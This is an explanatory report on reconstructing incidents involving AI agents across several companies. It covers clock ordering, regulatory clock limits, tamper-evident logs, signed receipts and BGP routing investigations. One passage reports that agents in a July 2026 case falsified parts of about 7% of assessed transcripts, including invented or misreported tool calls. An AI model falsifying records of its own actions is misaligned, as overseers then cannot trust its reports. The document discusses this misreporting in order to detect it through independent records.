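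By this definition, the tool's reply happened before the supplier's acceptance, because the reply reached the buyer, the buyer then sent the order, and the order reached the supplier. This is true however wrong the clocks are, as long as the investigator has matched the messages correctly.

Happened-before means only that the first event could have affected the second. To show that the tool's answer did reach the model, the investigator needs the text of the request sent to the model. The definition also assumes that each process does one thing at a time. The investigator therefore has to treat an agent that makes parallel calls as several processes, because an answer near the top of its log may have arrived too late to affect an order logged further down, if another branch had already prepared that order. Events that look concurrent in the logs may also be connected by something the logs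 don't record, such as a phone call between the supplier and the tool's operator.

Engineers have turned the relation into several kinds of clock. To compare them, add one more event to the example. Suppose that the tool's operator sent its customers a belated notice about the new unit, at 5.650 by the tool's clock. Leaving out the calls to the model, the clocks would read as follows:

| Event | Logical clock | Vector clock (buyer, tool, supplier) | Hybrid clock |
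|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer sends the tool call | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.000, 0) |
| Tool receives it | 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (3.100, 0) |
| Tool replies | 3 | (1, 2, 0) | (3.800, 0) |
| Buyer receives the reply | 4 | (2, 2, 0) | (3.800, 1) |
| Buyer sends the order | 5 | (3, 2, 0) | (3.800, 2) |
| Supplier receives it | 6 | (3, 2, 1) | (3.800, 3) |
| Supplier accepts | 7 | (3, 2, 2) | (3.800, 4) |
| Tool's operator sends the notice | 4 | (1, 3, 0) | (5.650, 0) |

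A *logical clock* is a counter. Each participant raises its counter between events and includes the value in every message. The recipient then sets its own counter higher than both the value in the message and its own last value. An event that happened before another always has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove that one event happened before the other. For example, the notice has a 4 and the acceptance a 7, although no chain of messages leads from one to the other. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) explains that a single number carries no information about whether events are concurrent.

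A *vector clock* keeps one counter for each participant. Under the rules in *The Computer System Trail* (2026), a participant raises its own counter at every event. When it receives a message, it also raises its copy of each other counter to the message's value if that value is higher. One event happened before another exactly when none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower. *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (2026) confirms that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. The notice has a higher second counter than the acceptance (3 against 2) but lower first and third counters, so the two events are concurrent, and a vector clock cannot show which came first in real time.

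A vector clock has a counter for every participant, so it becomes awkward when agents create temporary helpers. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) nevertheless attaches vector clocks to all messages between agents, so that a monitor can track which earlier events each agent could have known about. Companies may be less willing to do this with outsiders, because the counters reveal how busy each company's agents are. An investigation doesn't require it, because once the messages are matched, anyone with the logs can work out the counters, as in the table.

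A *hybrid logical clock* pairs a clock reading with a counter. *Session Guarantees with Raft and Hybrid Logical Clocks* (2018) explains that the two are combined because logical timestamps bear no relation to the time of day, while ordinary clocks can put an effect before its cause. In the version that *Efficient Two-Layered Monitor for Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems (Technical Report)* (2020) describes, the first number is the highest reading that a participant has taken from its own clock or received in a message. When a new event raises that number, the counter returns to zero; otherwise, it goes up by one.

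Hybrid clocks work best when the underlying clocks nearly agree. Here the tool's clock was three seconds ahead, and its reading of 3.800 spread to the buyer and the supplier, so five events share it. The timestamps put these events in the right order but give the wrong times. Hybrid clocks also have the same one-way guarantee as logical clocks. *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (2017) states that if one event happened before another, it has the lower timestamp. The reverse may not hold. The notice has a higher timestamp than the acceptance, yet it seems to have gone out slightly earlier once the offsets are corrected. Hybrid clocks suit databases, which have to order events as they occur, but an investigator is better off with ordinary clock readings and matched messages, because a hybrid timestamp blends the two.

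### Reporting events whose order remains uncertain

By the buyer's clock, the tool's operator sent the notice at 2.650 and the supplier accepted the order at 2.700, each with an error of up to 0.1. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) suggests treating such a time as an interval. If one event's interval ends before the other's begins, the first event came first. If the intervals overlap, the order has to come from other evidence, such as a message or the parent pointers in a trace. These two intervals overlap and no message connects the events, so the investigator should leave their order open:

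> By the buyer's clock, the stock-tool operator sent its notice between 2.55 and 2.75 seconds after 10:00:00, and the supplier accepted the order between 2.60 and 2.80 seconds after. We cannot determine which happened first, because the notice could have gone out anywhere from 0.25 seconds before the acceptance to 0.15 seconds after it, and we found no message that connects the two.

The last two figures combine the 0.05-second difference with the total error of 0.2 seconds (0.1 + 0.1). A timeline in the same report should put both events on one line, because readers will assume that an event listed above another happened first.

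The logs don't justify putting a probability on the notice having come first. That probability would be about 72% if each error were equally likely to fall anywhere within its limits, but the errors depend on how unequal the two directions were, and nothing in the logs suggests that every value was equally likely.

The investigator can often avoid comparing clocks by asking a more useful question. Here, whether the notice reached the buyer before the agent sent the order matters more than whether the notice went out before the supplier accepted the order. If the same machine at the buyer logged both the notice's arrival and the sending of the order, their timestamps need no correction.

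### How accurate the clocks need to be

Financial regulators have long required companies to keep their clocks close to official time, so the regulators' limits are a good measure of what is feasible.

| Clocks covered | Maximum difference from official time |
|---|---|
| US exchanges | 100 microseconds |
| US brokers | 50 milliseconds |
| US clocks used only for manual orders | 1 second |
| EU trading venues | 100 microseconds or 1 millisecond, depending on the system's speed |
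| EU firms engaged in high-frequency trading | 100 microseconds |
| EU trading by voice | 1 second |

The US values come from CAT NMS Plan's *What are the CAT clock synchronization standards for CAT Reporters?*, which concerns the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central record of US securities orders and trades. The EU values are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2025), and the rules have applied since March 2, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* (2025). The US values may change, since the US securities regulator, the SEC (2026), asked for public comments in April 2026 as part of a comprehensive review of the audit trail.

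These limits apply to each clock separately. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, noted in *Regulatory Notice 14-47* that if one firm's clock is 50 milliseconds slow and another's is 50 milliseconds fast, their records can be 100 milliseconds apart.

The EU matches the required clock accuracy to the speed of the activity. One second is enough where people respond by hand, because a single second is unlikely to contain many events. Agents are faster than people but much slower than high-frequency traders. The buyer's agent took 1.5 seconds to turn the tool's answer into an order. The actions that Hugging Face recovered from the July intrusion averaged one every 22 seconds, although many were probably much closer together.

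A limit of one second would be too loose for the purchase, because two clocks could then be two seconds apart, enough to make the tool's answer and the order appear in reverse. The brokers' limit of 50 milliseconds would be tight enough. Clocks would then be at most 0.1 seconds apart, and with messages that take 0.1 seconds each way, simple sorting would put all eight events in the right order, at worst with ties. This limit also seems feasible for ordinary companies, since every US broker has to meet it.

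Much greater accuracy would rarely be worth the cost, except for agents that trade at high speed. According to *Hybrid Logical Clocks* (2014), Google used GPS receivers and atomic clocks to keep clock uncertainty in its Spanner database to 6 milliseconds, and such equipment can be prohibitively expensive. Even then, the database had to wait whenever two uncertainty intervals overlapped.

For investigators, a record of how wrong the clocks were may be more useful than a strict limit, because they can correct for a clock that was three seconds fast if its operator logged the offset. FINRA's *6820. Clock Synchronization* (2017) requires brokers to log each synchronization and its result, note every time a clock exceeds the limit, and keep the log for five years. The buyer could ask for the same in its contracts with partners, along with millisecond timestamps for when each message was received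 and answered. NTP software also calculates the largest error it expects from all causes, which NTPsec, one such program, calls the root distance. A company that saved this figure with its logs would give investigators a range for the true time of each event.

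## Testing whether the records are complete and unaltered

The calculations so far assume that nobody has falsified the logs. For example, the investigator corrected the supplier's timestamps for a slow clock, but that correction would be useless if somebody at the supplier had typed in those entries a week later.

Records can mislead an investigator in four ways. Somebody may have altered an entry, perhaps by changing "10 pallets" to "100 pallets" after a complaint. Somebody may have invented an entry for an event that never happened. An entry may be missing because somebody deleted it or nobody wrote it. And a company may show one version of its log to the buyer and another to an auditor, which engineers call *equivocation*.

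The digests the buyer asked for in its preservation request can reveal only changes made after each company computed them. To rule out earlier changes, a company has to protect its logs as it writes them.

### Agents that write their own records

METR and Redwood Research found that agents in the July 2026 case had falsified parts of about 7% of the assessed transcripts, always on a small scale. An investigator should therefore check an agent's own account against records the agent could not change.

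How independent those records need to be depends on whom the investigator suspects. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) presents a scheme in which the software that runs the agent signs a receipt for every tool call. Investigators can compare the receipts with the model's output to find calls that were invented or left out, and results that were misreported, such as five results where the receipt records three. The receipts don't protect against a dishonest deployer, because the deployer controls both the software and the signing key.

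In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving a call sign the record, much as a notary witnesses a contract. The signature is most useful if the service also can't rewrite its own log, so it makes sense to start with the log.

### Linking entries in a hash chain

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it. The supplier's log might look like this, with the hashes shortened to four characters and H standing for the hash function:

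```
1  received order for 100 pallets   5b1e = H(0000, entry 1)
2  accepted order 58213             c07a = H(5b1e, entry 2)
3  notified the warehouse           19f4 = H(c07a, entry 3)
4  sent the shipment                e2d8 = H(19f4, entry 4)
```

If somebody changes the first entry to 10 pallets, its hash is no longer 5b1e, and every later hash changes too. Anyone who wrote down e2d8 at the time can recompute the chain and find that it no longer matches. Deleting or swapping entries has the same effect.

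But the supplier has the whole log, so it could change the first entry and recompute all four hashes. The new chain would be valid, and only somebody who had kept an old hash could detect the change.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 agent events at ten positions. The hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed the last entry because there is no later entry to check it against. The test must have left the later hashes unchanged, since a recomputed chain would have passed at every position. The 90% detection rate therefore applies only when the tamperer doesn't recompute the later hashes.

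### Proving that one entry belongs to a log

To check an entry in a hash chain, an investigator needs all the entries or hashes that follow it, up to one that somebody outside has kept. A Merkle tree shortens this check. The log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. For six entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                 root
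               /      \
          h1234        h56
         /     \      /   \
      h12     h34    h5    h6
     /   \   /   \
    h1   h2 h3   h4
```

Suppose the buyer has the root and the supplier wants to prove that the third entry is in the log. It sends the entry and three hashes, h4, h12 and h56. The buyer hashes the entry to get h3 and then computes

h34 = H(h3, h4)

h1234 = H(h12, h34)

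root = H(h1234, h56)

If the result equals the root the buyer already has, the entry is in the log. This is an *inclusion proof*. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the proof for a log with a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A *consistency proof* shows that a log has changed only by adding new entries at the end. When the log had four entries, its root was h1234. If the buyer kept that root, the supplier only has to send h56. The buyer combines the two and checks that the result matches the new root. If the supplier had changed any of the first four entries since then, the result would not match.

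### Keeping everyone on the same version

Both proofs depend on the root that the investigator holds. A dishonest supplier could build two trees, give the buyer the root of one and the auditor the root of the other, and provide valid proofs for each. The buyer and the auditor would discover this only by comparing their roots.

A forked log shows different versions of its history to different readers. Readers can detect this by directly comparing the roots they received, which are hashes that each summarize the log up to that point. Alternatively, outside witnesses can sign each root after checking that the log has only been added to since the previous one. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a hash for each batch of events on a blockchain, where anyone can read it. In their test, this exposed all ten forked logs, none of which the log's own checks had detected. At the prices they assumed,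 publishing a hash for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a secondary Ethereum network and $6,885 on the main one. With batches of that size, an agent that produces one event a second has up to 100 seconds of unpublished events at any time, and someone who takes over the machine can still rewrite them.

The protection itself adds little time or storage per event. Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds with every protection turned on, compared with 20.3 for plain logging. The difference is about 27 microseconds, though the paper's abstract mistakenly gives the total, about 48, as the added time. Each event took up 512 bytes instead of 272.

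Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed on a neutral go-between. The buyer and its partners already have contracts, so they could more easily send each other a signed root every hour and keep the ones they receive.

### PeerReview

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) is the most complete design for logs that several organizations can check. It was designed to let participants who do not trust one another prove who broke the rules and defend themselves against false accusations.

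Each participant keeps a hash chain of the messages it sends and receives. The hash of entry number k is

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ || sₖ || tₖ || H(cₖ))

where hₖ₋₁ is the previous hash, sₖ a sequence number, tₖ the type of entry (such as SEND or RECV) and cₖ its content. The sign || means that the parts are joined end to end. The participant then signs sₖ and hₖ together. This signed pair, called an *authenticator*, commits the participant to that entry and to everything before it.

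If the buyer and the supplier used PeerReview, the order would go through these steps:

1. The buyer's system logs the order as sent. It attaches its previous hash, the sequence number and its signature to the message.
2. The supplier's system computes the buyer's new hash from these values and checks the signature. If the signature is invalid, it discards the order.
3. The supplier's system logs the order as received, together with the buyer's authenticator, and returns an acknowledgment with an authenticator of its own.
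4. The buyer's system checks the acknowledgment. If none arrives, it sends a challenge to the supplier's witnesses, who pass it on to the supplier.

The supplier can't invent an order from the buyer, because the log entry would lack the buyer's signature. It also can't remove a real order later, because the buyer holds a signed hash that covers it.

The witnesses are other participants who check the supplier. They collect the signed hashes, called authenticators, that it has issued and ask it for all log entries between the earliest and the latest. If the supplier kept separate logs for two customers, it could not produce a single chain containing both sets of hashes.

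The witnesses also audit the supplier's behavior. They start a reference copy of its software from a saved state, feed it the recorded inputs and compare its outputs with those in the log. A difference proves a fault, and the witnesses then classify the supplier as *exposed*. If a participant does not answer a challenge, they classify it only as *suspected*, since its network may be down. It can clear itself by answering.

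PeerReview guarantees that a participant that follows the rules is never exposed as faulty or left permanently under suspicion. It also guarantees that if a fault affects such a participant, the witnesses will eventually expose or permanently suspect the culprit or an accomplice. The second guarantee requires at least one honest witness for every faulty participant.

PeerReview can't check information that comes from outside the system. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. PeerReview also detects only violations of the rules, and no rule forbade an order for 100 pallets. It would therefore have secured the evidence of the purchasing error without flagging the error.

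Most of the delay came from signatures. On a local network, an empty request to a file server took about 1.6 milliseconds instead of 0.1, which would hardly matter for an agent that takes seconds to respond. Audits used more of the servers' capacity. With two witnesses per server, each could handle only about a third of its usual requests, although it could postpone audits to quiet periods. In an email system with five witnesses per participant, average traffic rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

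The number of witnesses also grows with the system. If up to a tenth of 1,000 participants may be faulty, each needs 100 witnesses to be certain of having an honest one. With nine randomly chosen witnesses, the chance that all are faulty is

0.1⁹ = 0.000000001

or one in a billion, and the chance that this happens to any of the 1,000 participants is about one in a million. Accepting such small risks allowed the email system to grow from an estimated 130 participants to more than 10,000.

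Witnesses need a reason to do this work. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) presents a successor to PeerReview designed for systems with selfish participants. A supplier's other customers might well skip audits that take up their time and benefit somebody else, and the supplier probably wouldn't want them to read its log, so a paid auditor seems more realistic.

### From PeerReview to agents

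PeerReview's audits only work on software that always gives the same output for the same input, which hosted language models generally don't do. A company could treat the model's replies as recorded inputs and audit only the software around the model. The witnesses could then find out whether the buyer's software had changed a reply before sending the order, but not whether the model should have given that reply.

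The log is useful even without such audits. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that auditors could check it against written rules or a court could inspect it. For purchasing agents, one rule might be that no order may exceed the reported shortage when both are expressed in the same unit.

Reid and colleagues propose something similar for agents under federated governance. Each participant signs the record of what its own agents did in its systems. A shared identity system links each agent to a party that others can verify, so investigators can join the signed segments into one audit trail. In the purchasing error, the five companies would keep their own segments and hand over the parts about the order. This requires less of them than PeerReview does, because no company continuously checks another's log, but investigators learn of an inconsistency only when they ask for the records.

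Part of the necessary infrastructure is now an internet standard. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies can register signed statements in a log run by a *transparency service*. The service checks that a statement meets its registration policy, adds it to the log and returns a signed receipt. The receipt must support an inclusion proof, while consistency proofs are optional. The IETF wrote the standard with software supply chains in mind, but the service doesn't need to interpret the statements, which may even be encrypted.

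Several drafts apply this architecture to agents. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a common format for an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning text, so that companies with different software can sign and compare the records. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the agent's operator signs the records and an independent custodian runs the log. This would prevent the buyer from quietly changing a record after an incident, but not from registering a false one. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) limits a receipt's claim to what an agent "was recorded as doing". Another IETF draft covers what an agent did, including blocked actions, and leaves it to other records to show whether the agent had permission. These are proposals by individuals rather than standards, and they overlap enough that some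 will probably merge or disappear.

### Receipts from the other side

Most receipt systems for agents leave the signing key with the agent's operator. In Sello, Figuera's proposed protocol, the called service signs the receipts instead. If the stock-tool operator used Sello, each answer would produce a receipt with the time, the result status and hashes of the question and the answer. The tool operator would encrypt the receipt so that only the buyer could read it, and publish it in a public log. The buyer could then check its saved answer, "100 crates", against the hash. If they matched, the tool operator could not credibly claim to have reported pallets that morning.

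In Figuera's test on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28. Each receipt is 467 bytes, whatever the size of the answer. The log was simulated, so the times exclude network delay, but the agent doesn't have to wait for that delay if the service answers first and publishes the receipt afterwards.

The bigger difficulty is persuading services to issue receipts. Figuera writes that nobody has adopted Sello and that services have no inherent incentive to do so. Signet, the closest existing system, has let tool servers sign their responses with their own keys since version 0.4. Figuera nevertheless gives Signet no credit for signing by the receiver in the comparison table, which seems too harsh given the same paper's description of Signet.

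For an order, both sides have something to lose, so both should sign. A two-sided receipt could look like this:

```json
{
  "message": "msg-4821-3",
  "content": "100 pallets of item A-17",
  "sent": "2026-10-13T08:02:40Z",
  "buyer_signature": "...",
  "order": "58213",
  "accepted": "2026-10-13T08:02:41Z",
  "supplier_signature": "..."
}
```

The buyer signs the first three fields, and the supplier signs everything above its own signature. Each keeps a copy.

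Suppose the buyer insisted that its agent had ordered 10 pallets and that the supplier had added a zero. With ordinary logs, the investigator would have only each company's version of the order. With the receipt, the supplier could produce the buyer's signature on an order for 100 pallets, and the buyer would then have to argue that somebody had stolen its key.

| Claim in a dispute | What the receipt proves |
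|---|---|
| Buyer: "We ordered 10 pallets" | The buyer's key signed an order for 100 |
| Supplier: "We never accepted the order" | The supplier's key signed the acceptance |
| Buyer: "We needed only 100 crates" | Nothing, though a receipt from the stock tool would support the claim |
| Buyer: "We canceled five minutes later" | Nothing, unless the supplier also signed a receipt for the cancellation |
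| Supplier: "Your employee approved the quantity" | Nothing, unless the employee signed something too |

The cancellation is the hardest of these to resolve, because a supplier that wants to ignore a message can withhold its acknowledgment. PeerReview resends the message through witnesses, who can then confirm that the supplier had the chance to respond.

Reid and colleagues also propose that both agents confirm the terms in a structured form before they commit to a transaction. If that form had given the total in crates, the buyer's software could have detected the figure of 1,000 before the order became final.

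### False statements, missing events and collusion

A valid signature proves that somebody with the key committed to a statement, but the statement may still be false. If the stock tool had miscounted the crates, its operator would have signed the wrong number, and every hash and proof would still have passed verification. Entries that a system writes after an attacker takes it over can also be false and still pass. Bindschaedler and colleagues promise to protect only the entries written before the takeover.

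An event that nobody logged leaves no gap in the sequence numbers, because software numbers only the entries it writes. If an engineer at the stock-tool company changed the unit by hand and the system made no entry, the chain would still be unbroken. The investigator would have to infer the change from the buyer's saved answers. Messages between companies are less likely to be missing from the records, because both sides would have to leave them out.

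Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway that handles an agent's tool calls on attested hardware, which can also help prove which model answered. Outsiders could then check that the gateway was running the published recording software. They have not built this, and an agent that bypassed the gateway would still leave no record.

Similarly, the operator of a public log might return only 10 receipts when 20 match an investigator's search. All 10 would pass every check, and nothing in them would indicate that the others exist. Figuera proposes downloading the whole log, registering receipts with several independent logs, or having the operator sign a statement that its answer is complete. If the signed statement were false, it would at least be evidence against the operator.

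Two-sided receipts also fail if the two sides work together. The buyer and the supplier could sign a receipt for an order that never existed, perhaps to claim the loss from an insurer. To detect this, the investigator would need records from parties outside the scheme, such as the trucking company, the bank or the stock-tool operator. A genuine order would appear in most of these records, and faking them all would require more accomplices.

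An independent log makes it harder to invent such an order afterwards. The buyer and the supplier can put any date on a receipt, but the log adds its own time when it registers the receipt. Figuera therefore uses the log's time to decide whether a service signed a receipt before or after reporting its key stolen. A receipt for an October order that first appears in the log in December would need a good explanation.

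### Showing some entries and hiding the rest

A Merkle tree also lets a company prove that its records contain one entry without disclosing the rest. The supplier can give the investigator the entry for order 58213 and its inclusion proof. The other hashes in the proof don't reveal other customers' orders if each entry contains a random number, which keeps anyone from guessing an entry's text and checking the guess against its hash.

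Bindschaedler and colleagues separate each event into a small record and a larger encrypted payload. The record contains the time, the tool's name and a hash of the payload, and only the records go into the tree. Each batch of events has a key derived from one master key, and each event has a key derived from its batch key. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets three keys, decrypts those payloads and checks them against the hashes in the tree. The auditor can't derive the other keys from these three. But anyone who obtains a batch key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch.

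The company still chooses which entries to disclose, and a true entry can mislead if related entries are missing. The supplier might produce the order and withhold a cancellation that it had logged a few minutes later. The investigator should therefore ask for the records of every event in a fixed period, with the payloads still encrypted. The investigator would then see an entry from the buyer's agent at 08:07, though not its content, and could ask for the key to that entry. Disclosing every record also reveals how busy the supplier was during the period, which most suppliers would probably accept for an hour but not for a year.

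A company can also hide information more selectively if it divides its records finely. Slides from an IETF meeting recommend recording an agent's whole session as one item for archiving, but recording each tool call separately if part of the session may later have to be redacted or disclosed on its own. The deployer of a purchasing agent should record each call separately, because one session may include orders from several suppliers.

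Sometimes the investigator doesn't need the entry. Reid and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that let an agent certify that it has enough funds without revealing its balance. The buyer could similarly prove that an order was within its agent's spending limit without telling the supplier the limit.

None of these proofs can restore a lost record. If the supplier deletes the encrypted payload and nobody else has a copy, the tree still proves that an entry existed at 08:02, but no one can read what the buyer ordered.

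## Using outside observers: how internet routing failures are reconstructed

Every record discussed so far comes from a company that took part in the purchase, and even a signed log contains only what its owner chose to write. Investigators of internet routing failures can also use archives kept by organizations that had no part in the failure. These organizations continuously record the routing messages that networks send one another, so anyone can reconstruct much of a failure afterwards without asking the network operators for their logs.

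The internet consists of roughly 75,000 independent networks (Alfroy, Holterbach and colleagues, *The Next Generation of BGP Data Collection Platforms*, 2024), run by organizations such as phone companies, cloud providers and universities. Each network has a number, such as AS36561 for YouTube ("AS" stands for "autonomous system"), and uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell its neighbors which addresses it can reach. Nobody manages the internet as a whole. A network can join without permission or proof of competence, as APNIC's *Analysis of a route leak* (2025) explains.

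A block of addresses is called a *prefix*. In 208.65.153.0/24, the /24 means that the first 24 of each address's 32 bits are fixed. The other 8 can vary, so the block contains 2⁸ = 256 addresses. A /22 contains 1,024. If a router has routes to a large block and to a smaller block inside it, it uses the smaller block's route for addresses in the smaller block. A network can therefore attract traffic meant for someone else by announcing a smaller block of their addresses.

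Each announcement carries an *AS path*, the list of networks it has passed through. Read from right to left, the path `3333 12859 3491 17557` shows that AS17557 announced the route and that it reached AS3333 through AS3491 and then AS12859. Each router passes on only the route it selects as best, and many networks keep their policies confidential, so nobody sees every route.

### Hijacks and leaks

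In a *hijack*, a network announces somebody else's addresses as its own. Some attackers also forge the path so that it still ends with the true owner.

A *route leak* is "the propagation of routing announcement(s) beyond their intended scope", in the definition of Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues (2016), in *Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks*. The intended scope usually follows from who pays whom. A customer pays a provider to connect it to the rest of the internet, while peers exchange traffic between their own customers. A network should pass routes from a provider or a peer only to its customers, since it would otherwise carry other people's traffic for free. Sriram and colleagues list six types of leak:

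| Type | What the network does wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | Passes one provider's route to another provider |
| 2 | Passes one peer's route to another peer |
| 3 | Passes a provider's route to a peer |
| 4 | Passes a peer's route to a provider |
| 5 | Removes the path from a route it has learned and announces the addresses as its own |
| 6 | Announces small blocks that it meant to use only internally |

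Type 5 overlaps with hijacking, and people disagree about the terms. "Hijack" suggests malice and "leak" suggests an accident, but some incidents involve both, according to LACNIC's *A Brief History of the Internet's Biggest BGP Incidents*. Sriram and colleagues consider most leaks accidental. Outsiders usually can't read the contracts that define the intended scope, so they must infer it from the paths networks normally use.

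### YouTube and Pakistan Telecom, minute by minute

The two best-known public archives are RouteViews and the Routing Information Service (RIS), which belongs to RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East. Both operate *collectors*, devices that record routes from volunteer networks but carry no traffic. *Bias in Internet Measurement Platforms* (2023) reports that most collectors are at large exchange points, where many networks connect. The archives contain every update the collectors receive and, every few hours, a full copy of each volunteer router's table.

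On February 24, 2008, Pakistan's government wanted to block YouTube because of a video it considered offensive. Pakistan Telecom apparently set its own routers to discard traffic to 208.65.153.0/24, which contained all three addresses of youtube.com, according to NANOG's *YouTube Hijacked* (2008). The route then escaped to the rest of the world. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* reconstructs what followed from the RIS archive:

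| Time (UTC) | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before 18:47 | YouTube announces only 208.65.152.0/22 | Traffic reaches YouTube |
| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom (AS17557) announces 208.65.153.0/24, and its provider PCCW Global (AS3491) passes it on | Routers choose the smaller block and send YouTube's traffic to Pakistan |
| 18:49 | None | The false route has spread as far as it will in the RIS data |
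| 20:07 | YouTube announces the same /24 | Routers choose between two routes to the same block, often by the shorter path |
| 20:18 | YouTube announces 208.65.153.0/25 and 208.65.153.128/25 | Routers that receive these send the traffic to YouTube |
| 20:51 | The number 17557 appears twice in the false route's path | The path is longer, so more routers choose YouTube |
| 21:01 | PCCW withdraws the routes that Pakistan Telecom originated | The hijack ends |

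RIPE NCC's own network, AS3333, provides a good check on the entry for 20:51. Until then, AS3333 had used false paths. The shorter one, `3333 12859 3491 17557`, had four numbers, the same as YouTube's path, `3333 3356 3549 36561`. The extra 17557 made the false path five numbers long, and at 20:52 AS3333 switched to YouTube's path.

YouTube's two /25 blocks helped less than it may appear from the table. RIPE NCC later found that, of the networks that feed RIS, 112 had a route for the /22, 105 for the /24, and only 21 for the /25 it checked. Many networks reject blocks smaller than a /24, which probably explains the difference.

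Even with public data, accounts differ on how the hijack ended. According to a timeline on the website CircleID, the withdrawal came at 20:59:39 and PCCW disconnected Pakistan Telecom. RIPE NCC puts the last false announcement at 21:01:22 and says the disconnection was incomplete, because PCCW still carried routes from other Pakistani networks through Pakistan Telecom. A withdrawal takes time to spread, so both times could be right for different observers. RIPE NCC's account of the disconnection is more convincing because it identifies specific routes that remained.

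### Finding the network that broke the pattern

The 2008 investigators already knew from mailing lists which addresses to look up. A much larger leak occurred on June 24, 2019. *The deep-dive into how Verizon and a BGP Optimizer Knocked Large Parts* (Levy, 2019) lists each command used to search the RIPE archive, so readers can repeat the work.

Levy worked at Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, and started with a day's 691,318 updates for Cloudflare's addresses. Levy then kept only the updates whose paths showed that Verizon had received the route from one of its customers, Allegheny Technologies. That left 204,568 updates for 101 prefixes. The first arrived at 10:34:25 UTC and the last at 12:38:54, so the leak lasted just over two hours.

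A typical path was `3320 701 396531 33154 3356 13335`. Read from right to left, the route went from Cloudflare to the global carrier Level 3, then to DQE Communications, Allegheny, Verizon (701) and Deutsche Telekom. An investigator looks for the step where the path stops making business sense. DQE and Allegheny might have had an agreement to carry each other's traffic, so Levy didn't count that step as a leak. But Verizon had no good reason to reach Level 3, a carrier of its own size, through a small customer.

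Registration records supported this reading. The public routing registry listed the networks that this customer could be expected to announce, and Cloudflare was not among them. Cloudflare had also published *route origin authorizations*, signed records that name the network allowed to announce a prefix and the smallest block it may announce. One allowed 104.26.0.0/20 and nothing smaller, but the leaked route was for 104.26.0.0/21. Cloudflare had never announced that block, which route-optimization software had created by splitting the larger one.

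Networks that check announcements against these records, a practice called *origin validation*, would have rejected the /21. AT&T does this, and its traffic with Cloudflare showed no disturbance.

Levy was not neutral about Verizon, but the evidence came from an archive that neither company controlled. The archive had no direct feed from Verizon, so the count of 101 prefixes is a minimum. Levy's first list had only 20 prefixes because one of his commands used a wrong option.

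### Suspected spying in Venezuela

The archives can show what happened, but investigators still have to ask the operators why. Sometimes an operator explains publicly. When Cloudflare itself leaked routes from Miami for 25 minutes in January 2026, *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) attributed the leak to an error in an automated policy change. Without such an explanation, investigators have to weigh indirect evidence.

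On January 2, 2026, hours before US forces captured Venezuela's president, the state telephone company CANTV leaked routes to addresses of Dayco Telecom, a Venezuelan company. CANTV had learned the routes from one provider, Sparkle, and passed them to another, V.tal GlobeNet. A security newsletter suggested that somebody could have used the leak to collect intelligence.

In *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela*, Herdes offers a more ordinary explanation than spying. Many of the leaked paths contained CANTV's number nine times in a row, which made them less attractive to other networks, whereas a spy would want to attract traffic. CANTV was already a provider for Dayco, so it had less to gain from a detour. It had also leaked routes eleven times since the beginning of December.

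Herdes suspects that CANTV's rules let it pass on any route to a customer's addresses, even if the route hadn't come from that customer. Under such rules, if Dayco's direct route disappeared, CANTV could have passed on the route through Sparkle instead.

APNIC's *Ephemeral leaks and automated BGP route leak detection* (2026) adds timing data from RouteViews. When a route disappears, routers try one backup after another, and some of these backups briefly break the usual rules. One of the Dayco prefixes had just been unreachable for a few minutes. At GlobeNet, the path in the newsletter's main alert appeared at 15:40:19 UTC. Thirty seconds later, a slightly different leaked path that had existed before replaced it. According to the article, many of the leaks that automatic monitors report, perhaps most, are brief by-products of this search for a backup. An investigator should therefore check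 how long a leak lasted and how far it spread before looking for a culprit.

None of this rules out spying, as Herdes acknowledges. But the suspicion rested largely on the timing, and a network that leaks routes every few days will sometimes leak them just before a military operation.

### Telegram and the charge of sabotage

On June 16, 2026, India ordered a week-long block of the messaging service Telegram to prevent cheating in a medical school entrance exam. At 07:17 UTC the Indian carrier Rcom began announcing some of Telegram's addresses, and the announcements reached other countries. In a statement published by the Free Press Journal, Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, wrote that the "sabotage seems intentional" and might be part of a competitive war, since Meta, which owns WhatsApp, also owned part of Reliance. Rcom's network number, AS18101, belongs to the former Reliance Communications,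 not to Reliance Jio, which is presumably the company Durov had in mind.

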